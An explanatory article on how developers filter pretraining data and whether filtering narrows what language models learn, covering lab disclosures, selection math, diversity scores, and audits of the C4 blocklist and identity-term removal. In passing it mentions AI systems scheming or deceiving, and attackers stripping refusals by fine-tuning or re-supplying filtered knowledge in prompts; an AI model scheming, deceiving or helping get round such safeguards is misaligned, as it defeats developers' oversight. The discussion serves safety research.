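# Does Content Filtering of Pretraining Data Narrow What Language Models Learn?

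## What pretraining filters remove and what critics fear

Content filtering of pretraining data means deleting text from a language model's training corpus because of what the text says. Developers do it to keep out pornography, abuse, instructions for weapons and illegal material. Critics object that filtering also removes much other text, and that a model will respond badly when users bring up kinds of text it has never read.

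Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making such a model. At each point in a very large body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. After a huge number of these adjustments, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, fact, style and opinion, all drawn from that text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both put the text used in training at more than 10 trillion tokens.

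This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or behave well. Many developers add midtraining, a short late stage on selected, higher-quality data. Post-training comes last and shapes behaviour, for example by fine-tuning the model on sample answers or on human preferences. It can discourage a model from using something it has learned, whereas a pretraining filter is supposed to stop the model from learning it at all.

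### From web crawl to training corpus

Much of the raw text comes from the web, and both companies list Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, among their sources. A raw crawl is full of menus, spam and machine-generated filler, so developers run it through a series of filters, whose order varies by developer. For example, a crawl might include a page from a small clinic's website that explains how chlamydia spreads, how the test works and which antibiotics cure it. The page names body parts and sexual acts plainly, and below the article are a dozen readers' questions, written in slang and with some swearing.

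Language detection usually comes early. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes a filter in which a small, fast classifier scores each document for English, and the developer deletes documents that score below a cut-off, or threshold. This filter kept 28.2% of the data. Moving the threshold makes a filter stricter or looser. The clinic's page stays because it is in ordinary English.

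The next filters are simple quality rules. The same paper applies a repetition rule, which Google DeepMind's researchers devised for their model Gopher, because very repetitive text tends to be uninformative. This rule left 45.3% of the data. Another rule requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the", "of" and "with", which removes bare lists and keyword spam. It left 50.4%. The clinic writes in full sentences, so its text would pass the common-word rule, but the repetition rule might remove it if the crawler saved the "Book a free test" button under every heading.

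To filter with a quality classifier, a developer collects trusted documents, trains the classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and deletes pages that look too unlike the trusted ones. *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a survey of filtering methods by Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), reports that OpenAI's trusted documents for GPT-3 were Wikipedia, a collection of web pages called OpenWebText and a corpus of books. The clinic's article reads rather like an encyclopedia entry, but the readers' questions do not. The page as a whole therefore scores somewhere in the middle, and the developer's threshold determines whether it stays.

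Deduplication removes repeated text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting duplicates and near-duplicates to reduce memorisation. Suppose the clinic copied most of its article from a public-health leaflet that hundreds of other sites also copied. Deduplication keeps one copy. If that copy is on a site that a later filter blocks, the corpus loses the leaflet altogether.

Content filters pose a real risk to the page. The simplest kind is a blocklist, a list of words or sites that cause a document to be deleted or sent for review. The clinic's web address may contain the word "sex", its article names genitals, and its readers swear, so a strict word list would delete the page however sober its advice. The page is more likely to survive a toxicity classifier. In most of this research, "toxicity" means the score that an automatic classifier gives for insults, threats, profanity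 or sexual content. A calm medical page might get a middling score and pass a loose threshold. But cruder filters are more common. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining relies on simple rules about particular web addresses or explicit profanity, which remove a small amount of harmful content.

Developers rarely filter pretraining data with the tool that is best at interpreting context, in large part because running it on every document in the corpus costs too much. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that researchers at Anthropic built for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier that scored best on their labelled test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model that was too expensive to run over the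 whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples.

After filtering, the developer mixes the surviving sources and may upsample some of them, adding or repeating a kind of text so that it forms a larger share of the training data. At this stage, the retention rate, which is the share of documents of a given kind that survive a filter, matters far more than the loss of one clinic's page. If the rules that delete this page also delete nine in ten pages about sexual health, the model loses most of the text on a subject that nobody decided to remove.

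### Where quality ends and content begins

Two kinds of filter screened the clinic's page. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that removes text judged badly formed, repetitive or unlike a trusted reference collection. A content filter removes text because of its topic, tone or viewpoint. A viewpoint filter is a content filter that removes one side of a dispute. Deleting every page about contraception would be content filtering but not viewpoint filtering. Deleting the pages that recommend abstinence while keeping the ones that recommend condoms, or the reverse, would be viewpoint filtering.

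In practice, filters don't match these definitions neatly. A quality classifier doesn't measure quality directly. It scores text using statistics about which words and phrases are more common in a trusted set of documents than elsewhere. Wikipedia has many articles about battles, footballers and beetles, but no first-person accounts of a bad reaction to birth control pills. A classifier trained to prefer Wikipedia-like text learns this difference in subject along with differences in spelling and care, so it can give a well-written personal account the same low score as spam. The filter therefore selects by topic, even if its makers only wanted better prose.

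The overlap also appears in measurements. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* notes that filters that select educational text also tend to lower toxicity. Language filters can exclude people who write non-standard varieties of English, according to earlier work by Lucy and colleagues that Stranisci and Hardmeier cite. A developer that reports only "quality filtering" may therefore have changed what the corpus is about.

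### Eight families of harm filter

To find out what developers actually do about harmful text, Stranisci and Hardmeier went through 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the methods into eight families:

- Authoritative sources: train only on collections that researchers already trust, as Google did for BERT with Wikipedia and a corpus of books.
- Document seeding: choose web pages by an outside signal, such as links that Reddit users upvoted at least three times (the recipe for OpenWebText).
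- Quality-based filtering: delete pages too unlike a trusted collection, as for GPT-3.
- Toxicity classifiers: score text for abuse and delete the high scorers, as the makers of the open corpora The Pile and Dolma did.
- Rule-based filtering: flag text that contains a word from a list, the method behind C4, the corpus for Google's T5.
- URL blacklists: drop whole websites, as for RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models.
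- Human in the loop: have people choose or label the material; the makers of BLOOM held hackathons to draw up a list of sites worth crawling.
- Safety policy: filter by the company's own policy, on the company's own assessment, as Google reported for Gemini.

Three of the eight methods in the survey (authoritative sources, document seeding and quality-based filtering) involve no explicit test for harm. Their inclusion in a survey of harm filters suggests that the line between harm filters and other filters is loose. In the survey's own tests of seven filters, most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed sentences naming women at higher rates than sentences naming men.

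The survey also found that developers have become more secretive about filtering. Some earlier developers published enough for outsiders to check their work, and C4 was released in both filtered and unfiltered versions. With a few exceptions, such as Dolma, developers now tend to release neither their filtering scripts nor the results. Their reports give what the survey calls very generic descriptions. The report for Google's Gemma, for example, has only a short passage on "heuristics and model-based classifiers". For ten models, including DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Mixtral, the survey found no mention of harm filtering.

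### Why developers filter

Filters remove some material that no critic argues for keeping, such as child sexual abuse material, which is a crime to possess in most countries. Private addresses and identity numbers are a similar case, because a model can memorise them and repeat them to strangers. People can also abuse what a model learns. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, gives the example of image and video generators trained on human nudity, which people can use to make sexual deepfakes of someone without consent. For text, the worry is that a model trained to predict insults and threats will also produce them.

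Dangerous knowledge is a harder case, and here the argument for filtering is about timing. Chen and colleagues worry about people with basic technical training who want to build weapons of mass destruction. Once a model has learned the relevant facts, they argue, getting them out again is difficult: "unlearning" methods often leave the knowledge recoverable or damage other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, make the same complaint about after-the-fact methods in general, which adversaries can easily bypass. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A developer cannot recall them, and a user can strip out trained refusals by further fine-tuning. If the model never had the knowledge, there is less for that user to uncover. (Chen and colleagues suggest a further use, filtering out papers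 on how AI systems might scheme or deceive, in the hope of making models less able and less inclined to do so.)

The law also gives companies a reason to filter and to show that they do. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires that summary to cover the removal of illegal content, because a model might otherwise reproduce such content and spread it at scale. Fines run up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies don't have to report removing lawful text, such as text about sex, drugs or extremist politics. The template has an optional box for this, which OpenAI and Anthropic both left empty in the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

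### What the laboratories report

The three best-known American developers all say that they filter pretraining data, but they give few details. OpenAI describes its training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It says its measures to remove illegal material "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that its work on alignment, or making the model behave as intended, extended to the composition of the pretraining data. The card does not explain what changed, although critics of filtering would want to examine a deliberate change of this kind.

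Google is the most specific of the three about categories. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists pornographic content, violent content and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse, which the company filters "on a case-by-case basis". The *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* mentions only "safety filtering" in line with the company's commitments. Violent content could include gore sites, war reporting and much of twentieth-century history, and the Gemini 3 Pro card doesn't specify which of these Google removed. For later models, this information is harder to find. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the training data.

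In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" of illegal content. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", but does not say what the classifiers look for. Anthropic has also published experiments on filtering weapons knowledge, but these do not establish that the released Claude models went through the same filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from a smaller developer, describes filtering "not safe for work" content out of the corpus, scrubbing sensitive personal data, and plans to build detectors for individual harms. It does not say whether a sexual-health page counts as unsafe for work.

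*GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, found 80 of the EU summaries and 46 models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, that seemed to need one but had none. It grades the summaries from A+ to F. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+. The top grades went to small open projects such as Pleias in France and the Swiss model Apertus. The grades cover the whole summary, including copyright and data sources, so they are only a rough guide to openness about filters. Nobody outside the large laboratories can compute a retention rate from what the laboratories publish, so most of the evidence about what content filters do has to come from open corpora and from models that researchers train themselves.

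The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by Bengio and colleagues with guidance from over 100 experts, is the broadest official assessment, and it is guardedly favourable. It calls filtering an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities and finds it promising for open-weight models in particular. It cites a tenfold advantage over defences added after training in preventing harmful fine-tuning. But it lists more difficulties than benefits. Filtering a huge corpus is expensive, and filters make errors and can lower the quality of the dataset. The web is multilingual, and content moderation carries cultural biases. Whether a passage is harmful can also depend on context, since the same paragraph on how a virus spreads could help a nurse or someone who intends harm. The report also judges that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours,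 and that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data produces a model's abilities.

### Three separate claims

Critics tend to run several worries together under the heading of lost diversity. It helps to pull them apart, because any one of these could be true while the others are false:

- The model knows less outside the target. A filter aimed at pornography deletes the clinic's page, and the model then answers questions about chlamydia worse.
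- The model recognises and handles the removed material worse. It has read so few slurs that it misses one in a message it is supposed to moderate, or it cannot follow a patient who describes symptoms in slang.
- The model's viewpoint or behaviour shifts. The text that remains leans one way and the model leans with it, or a model with few examples of bad conduct turns out harder to train away from it.

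Unintended loss of knowledge or ability outside a filter's target is usually called collateral loss. A developer would count it as a success if a model could no longer explain how to culture a pathogen, so critics have to show damage to something the developer wanted to keep. Such damage is at least plausible. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter did most of its unwanted harm in ordinary chemistry and biology, which are close to the target, although they also found a threshold at which they could detect no significant drop. A fair test also has to keep the amount of text equal. They drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents, and any difference came from what the documents contained.

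The worry about recognition is more serious because moderators want models that can spot abuse, and a filter that weakens this ability undermines its own purpose. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from pretraining made models worse at classifying toxicity. A defender of filtering can reply that developers could teach recognition in post-training with a modest set of labelled examples. Whether that works as well as pretraining on unfiltered text is an empirical question.

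Shifts in viewpoint or behaviour are the hardest to assess because they concern propensity (what a model tends to do), while the other two claims are mostly about knowledge and ability (what a model can state or do). Filtering may affect propensity quite differently from knowledge and ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats durably suppressed that knowledge. The paper contrasts this with toxicity and compliance with harmful requests, where filtering did not seem to give lasting protection, and notes that harmful training data has sometimes led to safer models. It offers the speculative explanation that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen but not to be rude.

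## Theoretical arguments about what deletion does to a model

Content filters delete some kinds of page more often than others. Unlike random deletion, which would shrink a corpus without changing what it is about, this leaves a biased sample of what the developer collected. Statisticians have a way to describe such bias, which Rao (1984) traces to Fisher's 1934 work on how the method of finding cases distorts estimates of how common they are.

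### A filter as selection

Let r(x) be the chance that the filter keeps document x. The average of r over all documents on topic c is that topic's retention rate, and the average over the whole corpus is the overall rate. Then:

new share of c = old share of c × (average r within c) ÷ (average r overall)

A topic's share of the data stays the same if the filter keeps the topic's pages at the average rate, however strict the filter is. If the filter deletes little overall, that average rate is close to 1, so a topic that loses a large fraction of its pages loses nearly the same fraction of its share.

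An invented example shows how this can happen unnoticed. A corpus has 1,000,000 pages, of which 20,000 are abusive and 10,000 are harmless pages about a small group of people. The filter deletes 90% of the abusive pages. It also wrongly deletes 15% of the harmless pages about the group and 2% of the other harmless pages, perhaps because abusers often name the group too.

| Kind of page | Before | Deleted | Left |
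|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless, about the group | 10,000 | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| Other harmless | 970,000 | 19,400 | 950,600 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 38,900 | 961,100 |

In this made-up example, the filter deletes only 3.9% of the corpus, but under half of the deleted pages are abusive, because 2% of the large harmless majority is more pages than 90% of the small abusive minority. The group's share of harmless text falls from 1.02% to 0.89%. The developer could truthfully report that the filter catches 90% of abuse and deletes under 4% of pages, and readers would not learn that the group's share had fallen. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites real precedents for this pattern, two 2021 studies in which detoxifying the training data marginalised dialects and mentions of minority identities.

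A topic can lose far more than 15%, because a 3.9% cut could delete every page on any topic that makes up less than 3.9% of the corpus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports a case of uneven retention, though from quality rules rather than a content filter. Beam's developers tested standard web rules on the science, code and mathematics pages they had curated. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of the three collections, a loss equal to 13% of the whole training mixture.

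The formula also applies within a topic. If pages on some dispute are evenly split, and a filter keeps 90% of one side's pages and 60% of the other's, the split becomes 60 to 40. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* hypothesizes that language models are harmed little by changes in which subjects their training data covers, and much more by changes in what follows a given context. A model trained on enough text that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn the wrong capital. By that reasoning, reducing the amount of text about sexual health does less damage than filtering by viewpoint, which changes the mix of answers to a question that stays in the corpus.

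### What a diversity score can detect

Critics say that filtered data is less diverse, and testing this claim requires a measure of diversity. *Measuring Data* (2022) traces such measures largely to ecology. A common choice is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each topic's share of the corpus. The exponential of H is easier to interpret because it acts as an effective number of topics. For example, a hundred equally common topics give a value of 100. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses this exponential, called Hill-Shannon diversity, to compare the range of claims that different models make, because it balances frequent items against rare ones.

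That balance still gives a rare topic very little weight. If a corpus has a hundred equally common topics and one more that makes up 0.1% of the text, the effective number of topics is 100.3. If a filter deletes nine-tenths of the rare topic and nothing else, the corpus shrinks by 0.09% and the effective number falls to 100.1. Deleting the topic entirely brings it to 100, so a developer who tracked this score would see a total drop of only a third of one percent.

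Measuring balance by broad category misses even more. *CuraWeb* (2026) compares web corpora by top-level subject and calls its own the most balanced because its three largest categories (health, arts and entertainment, law and government) make up only 26.5% of it. This comparison can't show whether a filter removed the pages on sexual health and kept the ones on dieting.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that entropy also needs known shares for a list of categories and treats any two categories as completely unlike. The Vendi score avoids both problems. To calculate it, one computes the similarity of every pair of documents, normalises the resulting matrix, and applies the entropy formula to its eigenvalues instead of to topic shares (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). The score is 1 if all n documents are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar.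 But like entropy, it is a single figure for the whole corpus, and a small cluster of pages adds little to it. A list of retention rates by topic is much more useful for judging a filter than any of these scores.

### Rare topics need many examples

Losing 15% of a topic's pages matters only if the model needed those pages to learn the topic. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand. The researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy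 on questions that had many of them, but made little difference on questions that had few, because the model rarely answered those correctly anyway.

BLOOM gains roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, which makes a 15% loss look trivial. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar slope by asking models to list scholarly references on 24 topics. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithms of model size and the size of the topic's literature, which together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. On average, a tenfold larger literature added about eight points out of a hundred. On that slope, the group in the worked example would lose about half a point, and a topic that lost 90% of its pages would lose eight. The S shape also implies that removing pages does the most damage to topics a model half knows.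 However, these comparisons are between different topics, not between the same topic before and after deletion.

A critic therefore needs evidence of a steeper effect, which Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) provide in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. Longer training barely helped. A smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times at a 20% share and still scored near zero. They argue that a model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its prediction error the most, so it leaves out a rare fact until that fact appears often enough to reduce error more than other uses of the capacity. Close to that point, a small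 cut can cause a large loss. In one series of runs, making each biography about a tenth less frequent reduced accuracy from about 40% to near zero.

The sharp frequency threshold for learning a fact probably matters less for large models. Gu and colleagues found that a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer. They also found that deleting a random part of the biographies could help if the rest then appeared more often to fill the freed space. Other experiments show a more gradual effect of frequency. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted invented facts in the training text of small models, and accuracy climbed quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learn some facts with ten mentions or fewer and forget some with over a thousand.

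Defenders of filtering add that other pages cover the same facts. How much this helps depends on whether the filter's errors are independent. If ten pages state a fact and the filter independently has a 15% chance of deleting each one, it deletes all ten about six times in a billion. But if it deletes pages for containing a word that the fact can't be stated without, it deletes all ten. A developer can't easily make up the loss from another collection, either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that facts rare in one tended to be rare in the others.

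Another reply is that a narrow filter removes little text. Anthropic reports that its weapons filter cut a model's above-chance score on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, with no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose. This is good evidence against broad damage but weaker evidence about rare topics, because a general test contains few questions on any of them. A better test would be to train one model on filtered text and another on the same amount of unfiltered text, then question both about the harmless topics that lost the largest share of their text to the filter. Equal scores would count heavily against the argument from rarity, at least for that filter.

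### Knowing a harm in order to refuse it

Meta deliberately left toxic text in the training data for Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) argues that this allows the base model to be tuned for more tasks, including hate speech detection, and reduces the risk of accidentally filtering out some demographic groups. It also reports that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe.

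The reasoning behind that last point is that a model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones before it can refuse them. Post-training can teach a model to refuse based on a distinction it already makes. If the pretraining text never taught that distinction, a few thousand post-training examples have to teach both the distinction and the refusal. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) even proposes that developers add toxic text, on the theory that a concept becomes less entangled with others in the model when there is more training text about it.

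This argument is much stronger for some harms than for others. A model can refuse to help someone grow a pathogen without knowing the laboratory protocol, as long as it knows the pathogen is dangerous. Recognising a slur, however, mostly requires knowing what it means and whom it insults, which is also what someone needs to know to use it. The 2,000 abusive pages that survive in the worked example might be plenty, but they are the ones the filter failed to catch, and that may be a bigger problem than their number. A filter that matches words will leave coded insults and few blunt ones. It will also remove many pages that explain or condemn a slur, which are probably the best lessons in recognising one.

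Post-training can teach refusal, which is the usual reply to this argument, and Rathi and Radford found signs that filtering and refusal training can reinforce each other. But teaching facts after pretraining is harder. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) cites evidence that facts rare in pretraining remain difficult to learn even with a lot of fine-tuning. So a developer can probably teach a filtered model to decline a type of request, but may struggle to teach it the meanings of many slang terms. Researchers could test this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same small set of labelled examples of abuse, then measuring how much abuse that uses other words each model catches. If both caught equal shares, the argument would fail for that kind of harm.

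### Goodhart's law

A filter's score only approximates what the developer wants. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, two of which matter most for filters. In regressional Goodhart, the score correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, strong selection picks out unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds.

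In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) found that stricter quality filtering first helped a model and then hurt it. Gao attributes this to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. On this account, the stricter the filter, the more it selects pages that merely look like the trusted collection.

The simplest mathematical model doesn't predict that fall. Suppose a page's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance. Then a page's expected value is half its score, so raising the threshold still improves the average surviving page, but by only half as much as it raises the average score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this kind of model and also finds a very weak effect for normal errors. The effect becomes strong if extreme errors are more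 common than extreme values (formally, if the error has a thicker power-law tail). Most of the top-scoring pages are then those with the largest errors, and among them a higher score goes with a lower value. An example is spam that scores highly because it copies the phrasing of an encyclopedia.

Performance can also fall because the data loses variety, even without any unusual errors. How much a page adds to a training set depends on what else is in the set. The thousandth encyclopedia entry on footballers adds less than the first repair manual, but a filter that scores each page alone can't account for this. Gao similarly suspected that the classifier was excluding whole kinds of text that were scarce in its trusted collection. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) advises developers to use quality filters to remove bad data at scale rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset, which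 would lack diversity.

Strong selection may also be unnecessary for large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggests why with a toy model, a linear predictor that can store only a limited number of patterns. If the predictor has room for every pattern in the data, junk does no harm. If it doesn't, it drops the weakest patterns, and junk can take up space that useful text needs. The proof assumes that the predictor can perfectly separate junk from good text by its inputs. That assumption is generous, because a bad page can begin the same way as a good one.

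How much of this applies to content filters depends on how strict they are. OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 discarded about 98.7% of the data, while the filter in the worked example deletes 3.9%. A lenient filter runs into this problem when the developer tightens it. Suppose that to catch 95% of the abuse instead of 90%, the filter must wrongly delete 30% of the harmless pages about the group, up from 15%, and 5% of other harmless pages, also an increase. It then deletes another 31,600 pages, of which only 1,000 are abusive. Human readers could check a real filter for this by labelling a sample of the extra pages it removes each time it is tightened. If most of those pages were still harmful at the strictest setting, and models trained on the remaining data kept improving, Goodhart's law would be a poor objection to that filter.

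### Inference and later supply

Even if deletion weakens a model in some way, the safety gain could justify it. Critics doubt that the gain lasts, because a model may infer the missing knowledge or a user may supply it.

The evidence that models can infer unstated facts comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with made-up names, such as "City 50337". No document identified the place, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away from it. The fine-tuned model could still often say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 across the tasks both attempted. By analogy, a model might reconstruct a censored fact from ordinary laboratory protocols.

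The analogy is loose. The model received about 5,000 measurements for each hidden place and already knew a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to that knowledge. A weapons recipe has many steps, and a filter may have removed the background knowledge too. The researchers call the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models learning complex structures, but their models are old, and newer ones reason much better. Rathi and Radford found that their filters worked better on larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, but they say the trend might reverse at some size, once a model can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filters miss.

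A simpler way to restore deleted knowledge is to supply it later. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer who removes every trace of tigers from a model so that it can't reason about them. The model still needs the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, the last two for zebras, so a user can restore the concept of a tiger by writing that it is a big striped cat. Deleting those concepts too would ruin the model's ability to reason about zebras. The argument applies even when deletion is perfect or the model never saw the material, and the researchers conclude that developers must also screen a model's inputs and outputs. O'Brien, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, agrees that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, since attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt.

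Filtering can still hinder a novice if the user has to supply the missing information. Anyone can define a tiger in a sentence, but a novice who needs the model's help to build a weapon can't write out the missing steps. Web search weakens this defence because the model can search for material the user doesn't know.

Critics who combine this with the argument about lost breadth are inconsistent unless harmless knowledge is harder to restore than dangerous knowledge. If a user can restore dangerous knowledge through the prompt, a clinic can restore the contents of its chlamydia leaflet the same way, and Kandpal and colleagues found that giving models retrieved documents made them less dependent on their pretraining data. Harmless knowledge could well be harder to restore in practice, because an attacker knows what to look for, while a patient who gets a poor answer may not realise that anything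 is missing. The claim that deletion does not improve safety would be wrong if filtered models stayed well behind unfiltered ones at the dangerous task after both had received the same documents and search tools.

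## Audits of the text that filters delete

Researchers can study a filter's side effects without training a language model. They run the filter over a sample of crawled pages and compare how much it deletes from different groups, such as pages on one topic, in one dialect, or by authors from one region. The percentage of a group's pages that the filter deletes is its removal rate, and the percentage it keeps is its retention rate. The grouping is usually the least reliable step. Nobody can read millions of pages, so researchers have a second program label them, and that program's mistakes affect the rates.

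### The C4 blocklist

Most later audits cite *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), a study of C4, the corpus Google built for T5. Google made C4 from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and one of its rules deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene words, such as "porn" and "sex". The list's creators had meant it for a search engine's autocomplete, where a false match removes only one suggestion.

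Dodge and colleagues released the corpus with and without this blocklist applied. The version without it has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, and the version with it has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist therefore deleted under 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

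To see what those pages were about, the researchers sorted 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters were largely sexual and held only 31% of the pages. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Some pages in the non-sexual clusters may still have been hateful or obscene, so 31% is not the share that the list deleted correctly. But a page like the clinic's would have been one of many harmless pages that the list deleted.

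The audit also compared 22 kinds of identity term, including words for race and ethnicity, and found that words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with deletion. The researchers read a random sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind of text that Google wanted to remove, but the filter also removed acceptable pages about a subject that nobody had chosen to exclude.

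The dialect results are more uneven. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist deleted 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

However, a model trained on tweets may misclassify web pages. It may also label a page African American English partly because the page contains blocklisted words, such as a reclaimed slur, in which case the labeling itself selects pages that the blocklist will delete. The blocklist also can't explain most of the shortage of such text. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus and, based on the removal rates, only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. These pages were either rare in the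 crawl or deleted by earlier filters, plausibly C4's strict test for English.

Filters also make mistakes on old text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) examines public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In one newspaper collection, the word "bitch", which is on the usual blocklists, appeared often and always meant a female dog or other animal. A toxicity classifier built for modern web text also did badly. It tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters and seemed to give too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army".

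The web seems to contain more discussion of harmful subjects than harmful text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separated toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it (advice on preventing suicide, for example). Toxic pages made up 2.1–4.1% of the web corpora it examined, and topical pages 3.4–10.6%. Going by those ranges, a filter that couldn't tell the two apart would usually delete more topical pages than toxic ones.

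### Which people disappear

After surveying harm filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven of them on the same five samples of text, each containing about 100,000 English pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They used software to find people's names and match them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender, birthplace and occupation. The average sample contained about 128,000 mentions, 21.5% of which were of women. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that broadly covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

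| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Three toxicity classifiers (range) | 0.11–0.3% | 0.13–0.9% | 0.11–0.3% | 0.11–0.7% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia-style | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, WebText-style | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

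The sexual-word list, which Google used for C4, removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men. The WebText-style quality filter, which prefers pages that resemble those popular on Reddit, removed at least ten times as much text from most groups, but it removed more mentions of Western men (45%) than of Western women (33%). From these rates, we can calculate that the word list lowers women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the quality filter raises it to 24.7%. Using both filters would probably leave a higher proportion of women than in the raw crawl, but far fewer mentions of both men and women.

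The harm filters' removal rates would be higher in practice, because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists and toxicity classifiers to single sentences, while a rule like C4's deletes the whole page on which a listed word appears. But part of the gap between men and women comes from pornography. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most was "pornographic actor", which was not among that group's five most common occupations overall. For men, the removed occupations were similar to the original mix. The researchers accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. Their method covers only people notable enough for a Wikipedia article, so it can't show how filtering affects text about ordinary patients, pupils or neighbours.

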